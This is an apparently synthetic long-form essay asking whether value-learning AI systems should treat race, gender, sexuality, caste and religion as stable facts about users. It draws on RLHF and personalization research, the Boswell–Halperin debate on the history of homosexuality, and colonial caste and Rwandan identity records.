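# Should value-learning AI treat social identity categories as stable facts about people?

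## What value-learning systems are, and three ways a category can be stable

A value-learning system is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or words, and acts on the inference. Chat assistants are the most familiar kind. Many such systems also store or guess a user's social identity categories, which are groupings people use to sort themselves and others, such as race, gender, sexuality, caste and religion. People have long debated whether these categories refer to the same kinds of people everywhere. The historians John Boswell and David Halperin, for instance, disagreed about whether homosexuality existed before the modern term did. The question matters for AI because a system that has assigned someone a category may keep using it for as long as the record lasts.

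### How a system learns what people want

Nobody can write down everything people care about in a form that a machine could follow. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares the task to recognising a cat in a video. Programmers cannot state the rule, but a system can learn it from labelled examples. In value learning, people similarly label some outcomes as better than others, and the system generalises from those labels.

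Most chat assistants use a version of value learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Finally, they adjust the language model so its answers score well.

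The middle step runs mostly on comparisons. A rater sees two answers to one question and picks the better. Developers turn the picks into scores with a statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual picks most probable.

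That formula uses the same r for everyone. If 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like gentle ones, the fitted score for blunt answers is about 0.4 higher, and the final step then pushes the assistant towards bluntness for all users. Lambert also points out, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that preferences depend on context and drift during and after labelling. This is a problem for a method that collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

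A system can instead keep a model of each user. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a way to do this that needs little data from each one. Developers learn a few shared scoring functions, V, from a large pool of raters, and describe person n by a short list of weights, w_n, for how much each function counts for that person. The personal reward is then w_n V. For a new user, the system needs to estimate only the weights, and Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough. Other systems use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from their behaviour rather than from ratings. It normally assumes that the person already acts more or less optimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study the case where the person is still learning how to get what they want. They prove guarantees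 for some inference methods, and for other cases prove that no guarantee is possible.

### Where identity comes in

None of these methods requires data on anyone's race or religion. But when a new user hasn't rated anything yet, a system can use the ratings of other people in the same category to guess what the new user will like.

The simplest way for an identity category to enter a value-learning system is as a recorded label. Some assistants keep notes about a user and place them in front of each new question. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* by putting a memory line that said the user was a Black male in front of a medical question. Demographic conditioning means giving a model someone's group memberships so that it predicts or serves that person's preferences. In *Value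 Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) write it as the step from P(Y | X), the probability of rating Y on item X across all raters, to P(Y | X, D(r)), the probability when the model also has rater r's demographic description, D(r).

A system may also guess a user's identity. A first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation can shift a model's answers even when the user has stated no identity. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five open models matched conversations that differed only in such hints, then asked for five films. Hints associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints associated with White users changed none. Users cannot see or contest these guesses. Voices seem to matter less so far. *Personalization Without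 Stereotyping* (2026) reports that speech models made limited use of demographic cues in speakers' voices.

The results of Tonneau and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that the model works out a person's group and then applies what it has learned about that group. Across 14.8 million prompts on health, pay and legal problems, they measured how each kind of cue shifted the answers from a version with no cue. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while the shifts for a single group correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds of cue. How a prompt signalled identity therefore mattered more than which identity it signalled. Some of the similarity between groups is desirable, because the researchers chose questions on which race should make no difference. *DAIQ* (2025) warns that once a model puts an inferred attribute into its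 output, other software may log it, turning the guess into a profile that the user cannot inspect or correct.

Identity categories can enter a system that doesn't label its users, when developers choose a group whose views it should represent. Choosing such a group can be part of pluralistic alignment, the effort to train or steer AI to serve people with different values instead of one average person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three versions. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the full range of reasonable answers. A steerable model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. The last two require someone to say who is in the group. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural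 Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes the general point that "aligned" is an incomplete description unless it specifies for whom.

Developers who want an assistant to reflect Dalit opinion, for example, have to decide whose answers count and whether to use the average answer or the spread of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes training a separate reward model for each segment of a population, as well as the finer-grained option of fitting one reward function per person. Modeling by segment can flatten differences within a group. Less obviously, it can also reproduce outsiders' ideas of the group. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people. When they prompted the models to answer as a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision, the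 answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what its members wrote about themselves.

### Who gives the label

A label that people give themselves is evidence of how they describe themselves to a particular audience, while a label from a clerk or a classifier is evidence of how others sorted them, even when both labels use the same word. *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities* (Lu, Kay and McKee, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of Bob, who records himself as heterosexual on a workplace survey and looks only for men on a dating app. Bob supplied both labels himself, and they differ because he does not want to discuss his sexuality at the office. An insurer's model that merged the two sources would have to override one of his answers.

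When the two kinds of label conflict, a system can follow the assigned one even if nobody decided that it should. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 artificial conversations for three small open models. In some, the user stated a gender and then asked about things stereotypically linked to another, such as a man interested in clothing design. The researchers used simple classifiers to read the models' internal representation of the user, and found that in all three models the stereotype led to assumptions that contradicted the stated gender. They argue that the stated identity should persist, which seems right for addressing someone or choosing what to recommend. It is less clear for a question like "why do landlords keep turning me down?", where the answer may depend on how landlords classify the person.

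The choice of label rests on an older disagreement about what such labels refer to. Essentialism is the view that a category marks a real difference between people that exists whether or not a society names it, while constructionism is the view that the category exists because a society sorts people that way. Lu and colleagues, who favor constructionism, think AI research has adopted essentialism by default, since its datasets present identity as discrete, static and inherent. Neither view determines how long an engineer should keep a label, because a constructed category can outlast everyone now alive, and an essentialist can accept that people often misreport their category.

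### Three questions inside "stable fact"

Asking whether a social identity category is a stable fact about a person combines three questions that can have different answers. Category stability is whether the category exists, with the same meaning, in other societies and periods. Membership stability is whether a person stays in the same category over time and across settings. Predictive stability is whether belonging to the category keeps predicting what people want. In the notation for demographic conditioning, the first concerns the list of values that D can take, the second whether D(r) stays the same for one person r, and the third whether P(Y | X, D) stays the same while D stays the same.

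Suppose a system has advised Lúcia, an invented user, since 1980, when she was twenty and living in Recife, Brazil.

Lúcia has called herself a woman all her life, and everyone around her has agreed. Suppose that in 1980 this label predicted fairly well that she would want a job near home that she could leave when she married, because most women she knew wanted one. By 2010, the women she knows want much the same jobs as their brothers, and Lúcia wants to open a second bakery. Her membership in the category hasn't changed, but it no longer predicts what work she wants.

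Lúcia's religious label fails in a different way. In 1995 she leaves the Catholic Church for a Pentecostal one. Both churches still exist, and in her neighbourhood each still predicts whether a family will serve wine at a wedding. Only her membership has changed, so a system that still labels her Catholic orders wine for her daughter's reception.

A woman in Recife has always called herself *parda*, the Brazilian census term for people of mixed ancestry, and the category predicts as much about her there as it ever did. In 2000 she moves to Boston, where the forms have no such box, and a clerk ticks "Hispanic" for her, a word she has never applied to herself. The category did not carry over to Boston. Soares describes a similar problem in a much simpler setting. Programmers teach a system to value diamond by labelling outcomes according to their carbon atoms, and the system later adopts a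 physics whose basic units are protons, neutrons and electrons rather than atoms. It must then work out what the old labels refer to, which Soares calls ontology identification. The diamond case has a right answer, since carbon atoms are the ones with six protons, but *parda* may have no counterpart in Massachusetts.

The three failures can also trigger one another. Classifying people may change how they behave, which then changes the classification. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect.

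Two complications apply to almost any real user. First, a stable prediction can still be poor. When Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues gave a model raters' demographics, its predictions generally improved by a small and statistically insignificant amount, except on a survey of political opinion, where party affiliation helped a great deal. Second, a true label may not affect behaviour at a given moment. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, draw on personality research which found that trait-related behaviour varies more within one person from moment to moment than between people. They treat identity as a state that a situation brings out, so Lúcia may answer as a churchgoer on Sunday and as an employer on Monday, though both labels are true throughout. They also prove, under two stated assumptions, that simulated people with fixed profiles cannot reproduce the part of behaviour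 that is specific to a particular person in a particular situation. Their alternative, which selects an identity for each situation, came closer to real behaviour in some tests but did not fully match the real population in either dataset they tried.

### A permanent label or a dated report

Suppose Lúcia mentioned in 1980 that she was Catholic. A system that treats this as permanent stores only the label, infers her unknown preferences from those of other Catholics, and never asks her about it again. A system that treats it as a dated report also stores who said it, when, and in what setting. It too relies on other Catholics' preferences at first, but as the years pass it becomes less confident in the label, gives her own choices more weight than the group's, and eventually asks her whether she is still Catholic.

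The difference matters because people rarely say explicitly that an old record no longer applies. Lúcia would mention her new pastor without asking the system to delete "Catholic". Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this kind of indirect update with everyday facts, such as a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The best model they tested in May 2026 handled 55.2% of the queries correctly. Models often retrieved the newer evidence but still acted on the older information.

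A system can make the corresponding error when it stores information about a user, by reading too much into a single remark. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human annotators flagged 1,225 inferred user attributes as uncertain or wrong. In 53.9% of these, the system had inferred a broad or lasting trait from narrow or one-off evidence.

Dates are easy to add to a record. *Memory Tax* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an assistant to use the timestamps on its memories and, when memories conflict because something changed, to trust the most recent one unless the question is about an earlier time. That rule would have handled Lúcia's change of church. It doesn't help with Bob, because his two answers may date from the same week and the later one is no truer than the earlier one. His record has to include who he was talking to when he gave each answer.

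Asking people about their caste or sexuality every year is intrusive, and in some places a truthful answer is dangerous to have on file. A system can instead ask what people want without asking which category they belong to. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Mahbub et al., 2026) lists several methods that do this through well-chosen comparisons or open-ended conversation. Asking again can also miss new disagreements. Freedman worries about lock-in, where one era's values become very hard to change, and proposes periodically asking new participants some of the original questions and fitting new weights for them. But the shared scoring functions stay the same, so they may be unable to represent a disagreement that none of the first raters had.

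Lúcia's case has the same gap. A system that asked her every year whether she was a woman would have recorded "yes" every time and learned nothing about the second bakery. It needed newer evidence about what women wanted, or simply about what she did. In Boston, asking more often would not have made *parda* available again, because whoever designed the form had left it off.

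## The historians' dispute over whether homosexuality existed before the modern term

Historians cannot ask the dead how they would have classified themselves, so they have to judge from old texts whether a category existed in a past society. They have argued at length about whether homosexuality existed as a category before the word first appeared in print in 1869. Constructionists hold that the category is modern. Their opponents, whom constructionists call essentialists, reply that people classified one another by the sex they desired long before anyone coined the word.

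### What constructionists say did not exist

Constructionists accept that men have always loved and slept with men, and women with women. But they argue, as the classicist David Halperin did in *How to Do the History of Male Homosexuality* (2000), that before the modern period, and outside the West, no single category covered the whole range of acts, desires, temperaments and breaches of gender norms that "homosexuality" covers now. Older societies had categories for parts of that range, and some of those lasted for thousands of years.

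The sociologist Mary McIntosh made an early and influential version of the argument in *The Homosexual Role* (1968). She argued that homosexuality is a social role and that her contemporaries had mistaken it for a condition. A role, like that of a priest, needs a society that recognises it. She had three kinds of evidence. Anthropologists had described societies without the role, and in England it emerged only towards the end of the seventeenth century. Alfred Kinsey's surveys also showed that much homosexual behaviour took place outside the role, even in societies that had it. The survey evidence is the weakest of the three, because a gap between label and behaviour could also mean that homosexual people really do differ from others and hide it.

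The French philosopher Michel Foucault wrote the argument's most famous lines in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976). He wrote that church and civil law had treated sodomy as a forbidden act and the person who committed it only as an offender, while nineteenth-century doctors described a type of person, with a characteristic childhood, character and anatomy. "The sodomite had been a relapsed criminal; the homosexual was now a species," as *Utopia and Castration* translates him. Foucault dated the birth of this species to an article on "contrary sexual sensations" that the German doctor Karl Westphal published in 1870 (Halperin gives August 1869). Many readers have taken such an exact date as bravado. Halperin, quoted in *Utopia and Castration*, thinks Foucault was comparing a legal and a medical way of condemning people, and that he left open whether earlier people had sexual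 identities of some kind.

Westphal's cases make the date look even odder. One patient was a servant whom police had arrested at a Berlin railway station in 1868 for wearing women's clothes. He had felt a drive to dress as a woman since he was eight, went dancing with women, and said he had refused many offers of sex from men. Westphal still diagnosed him with contrary sexual feeling. Halperin explains that this category concerned people who felt alienated from their own sex, and that desire for men was only one possible symptom. The article that Foucault treated as marking the birth of the homosexual therefore described a category that would exclude many gay men today and include some people who are not gay.

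Other constructionists made broader claims. Robert Padgug argued that pre-capitalist societies recognised no unified set of homosexual acts, let alone a kind of person defined by them. Jeffrey Weeks argued that medieval Europeans saw homosexuality as a potential in every sinner. Constructionists disagreed about when the category appeared. Laipson (1992) notes in *From Boudoir to Bookstore* that Weeks dated it to the nineteenth century and Randolph Trumbach to the eighteenth, and McIntosh had already dated it earlier than either.

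The historians probably give different dates because each was looking for something different. In 1725 a campaigner for moral reform visited a London "molly house", a tavern where effeminate men gathered, and found forty or fifty of them dancing, curtsying, mimicking women's voices and going off in couples to be "married". A historian who looks for a role and a meeting place will find the category there, well over a century before one who looks for a diagnosis. Laipson reports that Halperin, in *One Hundred Years of Homosexuality* (1990), argued that historians should stop tracing homosexuality as if it were a thing and study how people in each society gave meaning to same-sex contact.

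### Boswell's answer

John Boswell, a historian at Yale, argued in 1980 that gay people were a recognisable presence in Western society from Greco-Roman times onwards. He answered the constructionists in an essay of the early 1980s, which he reissued with a postscript as *Revolutions, Universals, and Sexual Categories* (1989). It begins with the medieval dispute between realists, who thought that people have categories because they notice real distinctions in the world, and nominalists, who thought that categories are only names that people agree to use. Boswell cast the constructionists as nominalists. He thought the dispute mattered a great deal because, if they were right, gay people had a history only in the few societies that believed in the category.

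Boswell used gravity to illustrate both sides' mistakes. A nominalist might say that gravity did not exist before Newton because no earlier text mentions it. A realist might answer that Roman writers often mention *gravitas*. But things fell before Newton, and ancient writers recorded it, while *gravitas* means heaviness, which anyone can notice without understanding the force behind it. He thought the two sides could agree on all this if they set the word aside and asked what the sources describe.

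The comparison has a limit, which he admitted. Scientists had not agreed on what makes people desire one sex or the other, so nobody could check an ancient description of desire against an established theory, as one can with falling stones. Boswell could still ask whether people in the past had ideas about sexuality like the modern ones. For that purpose he sorted such ideas into three types:

- **Type A:** everyone can desire either sex, and law, custom or circumstance decides what each person does.
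- **Type B:** people come in two or more kinds, usually according to the sex they desire, even if their society makes them hide it or keeps them from seeing it.
- **Type C:** one kind of desire is normal, and the others are sinful, unnatural or sick.

Padgug's claim implied that type B was modern, so Boswell looked for it in earlier periods. The other side often cited Plutarch's *Dialogue on Love*, which says that a noble lover of beauty will be drawn to it in both sexes and will not think males and females differ as much in love as they do in their clothes. This view is plainly type A, but Boswell pointed out that Plutarch is arguing against somebody. The polemical tone suggests that the opposite view, that lovers come in kinds, had serious supporters.

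Boswell read a genre of ancient debates about love in the same way. Typically, one speaker loves only women, the other loves only males, and each finds the other's taste disgusting. Boswell conceded that the genre also supports the opposite reading, since a man who gives reasons for his preference seems to think he might have had a different one. Other texts are more direct. Qusta ibn Luqa, who wrote on psychology in the ninth century, divided men into those disposed towards women, those disposed towards other men, and those disposed towards both, although he had no names for the three groups. Alan of Lille divided his twelfth-century contemporaries into the same three groups. In a Greek novel by Xenophon of Ephesus, the heroine Anthia finds her lover again after a long separation and asks only whether he has slept with other women. She knows that men have wanted him, but she seems to assume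 that he does not want them.

Boswell also explained why a society might say little in public about a distinction that individuals noticed. People can see skin colour even in societies that attach no importance to it. A man who praises a handsome youth needs no special label where people admire male beauty openly, as Boswell thought Greeks and Muslims did. But a church that judges sex by whether it can produce children sets same-sex acts apart. On this account, a society's categories can change for reasons that have little to do with what its members desire.

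His own definition changed over the decade. In 1980 he counted people as gay if they were conscious of an inclination towards their own sex as a distinguishing characteristic. By 1989 he counted anyone whose erotic interest was mainly in their own sex, whether or not they thought it set them apart. The first definition depends on how people see themselves, while the second lets an observer apply the label to someone who has never considered whether it fits them. An AI system that guesses a user's orientation from their viewing history relies on something like the second definition.

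Boswell never accepted the label "essentialist". He said he was agnostic about the origins of sexuality, and that different societies might build similar sexual categories, just as they have built political systems similar enough to all be called oligarchies. He and Foucault were also on better terms than is usually thought. Charmaille (2020), in *Queer Strategies of Gay History*, describes Boswell as a guide for the last three volumes of Foucault's history of sexuality.

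### Preferences, types of person and the Roman *cinaedus*

Halperin accepts much of Boswell's evidence but disputes what it proves. In his view, the men in the ancient debates have a sexual preference without a sexual orientation. They present their taste as a choice that expresses their values, they often admit that they can see the appeal of the other side, and nothing in their looks or manners sets them apart. He compares this kind of preference to vegetarianism. He adds that nearly all the evidence of conscious preference comes from conventionally masculine men of high standing talking about the people they pursued.

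If a value-learning system only has to predict whom a man will court, knowing his lasting preference is enough, and Boswell's texts show that ancient writers could describe such a preference. The system goes wrong when it treats the preference as a sign of everything else the modern category suggests, such as how the man dresses or whether he will marry a woman.

Some of the constructionists' best evidence from outside literature comes from court records in Florence. Between 1432 and 1502, the authorities formally implicated as many as 17,000 people in sodomy, in a city of 40,000. Two out of three men who reached the age of forty in that period had been accused at least once. An accusation made against most men can hardly have marked out a minority with a distinct nature. Sexual roles depended on age. About 90% of the passive partners were eighteen or younger, while 93% of the active ones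 were nineteen or older. Most of the active partners were also younger than thirty to thirty-five, the age at which Florentine men usually married. As he grew older, a Florentine could move from the passive role to the active one and then marry.

The classicist Amy Richlin raised a different objection to the constructionists. In *Not before Homosexuality* (1993), she argued that Romans did recognise a type of man, the *cinaedus*, who was much like the modern homosexual. The *cinaedus* was an adult man who wanted the passive role with other men, and Richlin held that he faced stigma and legal disadvantages comparable to those of homosexual men in modern times. Saying that homosexuality did not exist in Rome risks overlooking these men.

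In his later account, Halperin partly agrees with Richlin's side. He accepts that the *cinaedus* was a type of person, whom Romans thought they could recognise by his walk, voice and clothes. But Romans defined the type by his failure to be masculine, and a man could have sex with women and still be a *cinaedus*. The modern word "homosexual" fits him only partly, and it also covers his male partners, whom Romans did not label this way.

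### The Ottoman Arab provinces

Khaled El-Rouayheb's *Before Homosexuality in the Arab-Islamic World, 1500-1800* (2005) examines the dispute through Arabic sources. Historians had found the period contradictory because Islamic law forbade homosexuality while respected men openly wrote love poems to youths. Abdallah al-Shabrawi, rector of the Azhar college in Cairo for over thirty years, addressed one to a youth named Ibrahim. El-Rouayheb argues that the contradiction appears only if one assumes that the poems and the forbidden acts are instances of the same thing. The jurists condemned *liwat*, which meant anal intercourse between men and did not include writing love poems. He compares this to Europeans who admired passionate love between an unmarried man and woman but condemned sex before marriage, and whom nobody describes as both tolerant and intolerant of heterosexuality.

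El-Rouayheb finds that the word "homosexuality" captures none of three distinctions that mattered a great deal at the time. People judged the active and the passive partner differently, and they separated passionate love from lust. The law punished anal intercourse far more severely than kissing or fondling. An adult man who wanted the passive role was said to have *ubna*, a term nobody applied to his partner. Schmidtke (1999), in *Homoeroticism and Homosexuality in Islam*, says contemporaries regarded *ubna* as pathological.

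Boswell had used earlier Arabic texts to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The two historians differ partly because Qusta wrote more than six centuries before El-Rouayheb's period begins. Their aims also differ, since Boswell needs to show only that someone distinguished men who desire men from men who desire women, while El-Rouayheb asks which distinctions governed how judges, poets and parents behaved. On that question, El-Rouayheb's evidence is stronger. Boswell himself warned against treating attitudes to *ubna* as attitudes to homosexuality in general.

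The modern category reached Arabic later, through translation. The term *shudhudh jinsi*, or "sexual deviance", translates a late nineteenth-century Western concept, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Arab and Muslim Evolution of Deviance in Homosexuality*. In an Arabic history from 1999 cited by El-Rouayheb, the writer groups sodomy, effeminate passivity, the love of boys and lesbianism under this term, apparently unaware that the category came from Europe. A language model trained on present-day Arabic would probably group them the same way, because many people now use the term that way.

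The relations in the Ottoman texts were almost always between a man and an adolescent boy, which people today rightly regard as abuse. A system that labeled these texts "gay" would associate gay men with a practice that the modern category does not imply, and would revive an old slander against them.

### Four older traditions inside one modern word

By 2000, Halperin had stopped arguing for a clean break between past and present. The literary critic Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick had criticised him for treating the present-day notion of homosexuality as more coherent than it is when he contrasted it with older categories. He came to agree with her, and explained the incoherence by arguing that the modern category still contains at least four older ways of talking about men, each with its own history.

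One category is effeminacy, which Europeans long associated with men who gave themselves up to pleasure, often with women. Another is active sodomy, in which a man penetrates someone below him in age or rank. A third is friendship. Montaigne wrote, without fear of scandal, that his soul and his friend's had blended until the seam between them disappeared. His readers thought of sex as something between unequals, so his insistence on equality marked the friendship as nonsexual. The last is passivity or inversion, the tradition of the *cinaedus* and the London mollies.

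Modern homosexuality cuts across all of these because it makes the sex of the partner decisive. Kinsey applied this new rule strictly. Some men still used the older rule and considered themselves straight because they took only one role with other men, but Kinsey dismissed this as propaganda. Halperin summarises the differences in a chart, part of which follows, though he calls his answers debatable.

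| Tradition | Is it an orientation? | Does it involve gender deviance? | Does it involve same-sex desire? | Does it class women and men together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effeminacy | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Active sodomy | Not really | No (?) | Yes, for at least one partner | No |
| Friendship | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Passivity or inversion | Yes (?) | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Homosexuality | Yes | Maybe | Yes | Yes |

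By this stage the two sides had come close together. Halperin grants that some things persist across periods and that ancient men voiced conscious and sometimes exclusive preferences. In 1976 Jonathan Ned Katz wrote about "gay" colonists in early America as if they were identical to gay people of his own day, but by 1983 he had become a constructionist. In OutHistory's *Envisioning the World We Make* (2016), he insists that no constructionist ever denied that some people were always drawn mainly to their own sex, or that others noticed them. Boswell granted that no two societies sort people identically, that the distinction had almost no public role in ancient cities, and that type B ideas may have been rare for long periods. Few scholars now defend essentialism by name, although Katz mentions Rictor Norton as one who does.

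Historians still disagree about how much two categories must have in common before one word can describe both. Boswell pointed out that historians write about the "colonial United States", though no such country existed, and that this misleads nobody if they explain how the earlier thing relates to the later one. Halperin replies in effect that "gay" suggests more to readers than a place name does, because they assume the rest of the modern category without noticing. An AI system that works with historical texts could follow Boswell's convention and still meet Halperin's objection by keeping "homosexuality" as a search term and storing beside it the word that each source used, with its date and what it meant there.

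### What a model would make of a perfumed man

Effeminacy is the tradition most likely to mislead a present-day reader. The Greek novelist Chariton describes a man with gleaming, scented hair, made-up eyes, a soft cloak, fine shoes and heavy rings. Chariton's readers would have recognised him as a man who pursued other men's wives, though many people today would guess that he is gay. Artemidorus, who wrote a Greek manual of dream interpretation, warned that a man who dreamed of wearing make-up or jewellery would suffer disgrace as an adulterer. In a dialogue traditionally attributed to Lucian, the speaker who prefers women uses cosmetics, while the one who prefers boys is aggressively manly.

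Halperin explains that men expected one another to be rough and to master their appetites, qualities they showed in war and public life. To them, a man who made himself smooth and fragrant to please women had chosen love over war. The idea was still current when Shakespeare had Romeo complain that Juliet's beauty had made him effeminate.

Suppose someone gives Chariton's description to a model that has learned its associations from present-day text and asks whom the man is likely to be courting. Some invented figures show how the answer goes wrong. Say that 5% of men mainly desire men, and that today 20% of them wear scent and eye make-up together, against 1% of other men. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a man who wears both desires men:

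(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

If 2% of the men in Chariton's city who mainly desired men wore make-up, and 4% of other men did, the same rule gives a chance of less than 3% that a man wearing make-up mainly desired men. The make-up should therefore lower the model's estimate from 5%, but the estimate rises about tenfold.

If the man then asked for help with a love poem, the model might address it to a man. It would also miss the danger that a Greek husband would have seen at once. Correcting the model might not be enough, since stereotypes outweighed a stated gender in the small models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested.

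A rule that perfume meant womanising before a certain date would fail too. The Roman leader Scipio Aemilianus described an opponent as a man who wore perfume, preened at a mirror, plucked his beard and thighs, and was fond of men, and concluded that he was a *cinaedus*. But Scipio was denouncing an enemy, and Halperin notes that men never claimed this label for themselves and that accusers almost always supplied it. To interpret the perfume correctly, a model would need the rest of the description, the date and place, and some idea of what the speaker stood to gain.

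Both calculations assume that "mainly desires men" is the right thing to estimate, which the historians dispute. Chariton's readers cared more about whether a man was hard or soft. This is a question of category stability, the kind of stability the dispute mainly bears on. Much of the evidence is against such stability. Athens, Florence and Cairo sorted men into different sets of categories, although writers in many places could describe a settled preference for one sex. The perfume example bears on predictive stability, because the same cue points to different desires in different periods. The dispute offers much less evidence about membership stability, since most of the texts show a person at a single moment.

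### Who wrote the evidence

Nearly all the surviving evidence comes from literate men of some standing, who wrote about other men. Boswell notes that Saadia Gaon, a Jewish scholar in the tenth-century Islamic world, compared men's love for their wives with men's love for one another but did not mention whom the wives loved. Boswell also says that Aristophanes' speech in Plato's *Symposium* is the only text from classical Athens to mention lesbianism as a concept. Categories for women may have developed separately. Amer (2009), in *Medieval Arab Lesbians and Lesbian-Like Women*, points out that medieval Arabic had a specific word for sex between women, while medieval Europe had none.

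The perspective of the younger or lower-ranking partner is almost as hard to recover. Convention at the time held that he had no desire of his own, and his elders wrote the texts. Boswell adds that the members of an ancient household were often the legal or effective property of the man who headed it, so what looks like sexual freedom in the sources may have been his freedom to exploit them.

Poorer people may have had different interests. In an MRZine review of a study by Dror Ze'evi, El-Rouayheb observes that homoeroticism is prominent in elite poetry and sermons but marginal in Ottoman shadow plays, a popular entertainment. Even this is uncertain, because the surviving scripts are recent and later editors had cleaned them up. Court records include more people of lower status, but they mostly preserve cases in which something had gone wrong. Semerdjian (2012) examines a 1735 conviction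 in which a court expelled a youth named Muhammad from his neighbourhood over alleged liaisons with men. The neighbours may have been acting against prostitution, or the case may reflect a wider alarm about Sufi ceremonies that involved gazing at beardless boys. Such policing was rare, so one case is weak evidence of how most people lived.

A lack of historical evidence is especially easy to misread. Wurts (2023), in *John Boswell’s History of (Eurochristian) Sexuality and the Case for Transcendental Somatics*, quotes Boswell on the anthropologists who studied rites that made two men brothers and took the lack of clear evidence for homosexual feeling as proof that there was none. Yet nobody concludes that nineteenth-century married couples were not in love just because it is nearly impossible to show that most of them were.

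Translators also altered the record. The Egyptian scholar Rifa'a al-Tahtawi, who visited Paris in the nineteenth century, noted that it was unacceptable for a Frenchman to write that he loved a boy, and that French translators of Arabic love poetry changed the boy to a girl or to "a person". A model trained only on the French version of a poem would treat it as evidence that its author loved women.

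## When states recorded race, caste and ethnicity, and what the records changed

Governments that count people by race or caste must decide which categories exist and who belongs in each. Some historians argue that these decisions change society, because people organise around a category once officials record it, and then find it harder to leave. The best-known examples are caste in British India, Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda under Belgian rule, and race in apartheid South Africa. In each country the categories were older than the records, and the government also made laws about land, work or office, so nobody can observe the effect of record-keeping alone. If these historians are right, AI systems that store user profiles could have a similar effect.

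### Caste in the British censuses of India

Most Indians were born into a *jati*, a group whose members usually married one another and often shared an occupation. There were thousands of *jatis*, many known only in one region, and neighbours could disagree about how they ranked. Sanskrit texts described four ranked orders, the *varnas*, but many *jatis* had no agreed place among them.

British officials asked about caste in each census from 1872 to 1931, and had to merge thousands of local names to make tables. In 1901 the census commissioner, Herbert Risley, told his staff to rank castes according to what they judged local opinion to be. Caste associations responded by petitioning for better names and higher ranks. The official in charge of the 1911 census in Bengal reported that the petitions he received weighed one and a half maunds, or more than 50 kilograms.

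In *Castes of Mind* (2001), the anthropologist Nicholas Dirks made the best-known case that colonial rule remade caste. Before colonial rule, Indians identified with villages, sects, lineages and kings as well as caste, and a king could raise a group's standing by granting it land or honours. Under the British, Dirks argued, "caste" became the one term that organised all these loyalties, and it lost its connection to royal politics. This is a narrower claim than the one critics sometimes attribute to him, that the British invented caste.

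In *Caste, Society and Politics in India* (1999), Susan Bayly dated much of the hardening of caste earlier, to the eighteenth century, when the rulers of new kingdoms adopted caste norms to look legitimate. The British still controlled little of India then. Sumit Guha added in *The Politics of Identity and Enumeration in India* (2003) that Indian rulers had long counted their subjects by community, often to tax them. An official in the kingdom of Marwar listed the households of its towns by caste around 1660.

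Genetic evidence also suggests that caste boundaries are old. Moorjani and colleagues estimated in *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India* (2013) that people of different ancestries mixed widely until about 1,900 years ago, after which marriage within the group became the norm. This rules out the idea that the census created closed marriage groups. It does little to weaken Dirks's argument, because a group can marry within itself for centuries without holding a rank in a table that covers a whole province.

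The petitions show that the census gave people a reason to compete over rank on a much larger scale. They also show groups using the census to change their position, which we would not expect if recording fixed people in place. Individuals carried no caste card and the census itself gave them no rights, but other laws attached consequences to birth. From 1871 the British registered whole communities as hereditary criminals and made their members report to the police. A 1900 law in Punjab made group boundaries matter more by restricting purchases of farmland to listed "agricultural tribes". This also gave people a reason to cross those boundaries, and the economist Guilhem Cassan found in *Identity-Based Policies and Identity Manipulation* (2015) that people responded by claiming to belong to the listed groups.

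### Hutu and Tutsi on Rwandan identity cards

Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language, belonged to the same clans and lived on the same hills. By the nineteenth century, people associated "Tutsi" with cattle, wealth and closeness to the royal court, and "Hutu" with farming and subordination. A Hutu family that gained enough cattle and powerful friends could eventually count as Tutsi, a change Rwandans called *kwihutura*, though historians disagree about how often it happened. The boundary was hardening before Europeans ruled. King Rwabugiri, who reigned until 1895, imposed a form of forced labour on Hutu farmers but not on Tutsi.

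Belgium took Rwanda from Germany in 1916. Its officials believed that Tutsi were a superior race from further north, and over the next two decades they removed Hutu chiefs and gave nearly all such posts to Tutsi. In the early 1930s they registered the population and issued identity cards that named each holder as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, a small third group. Historians have found little evidence for the popular story that the Belgians generally counted anyone with ten cows as Tutsi. According to Alison Des Forges in *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), people mostly declared their own group. About 84% said Hutu, 15% Tutsi and 1% Twa. Children then took their father's group, so a man's answer also determined how his descendants were labelled.

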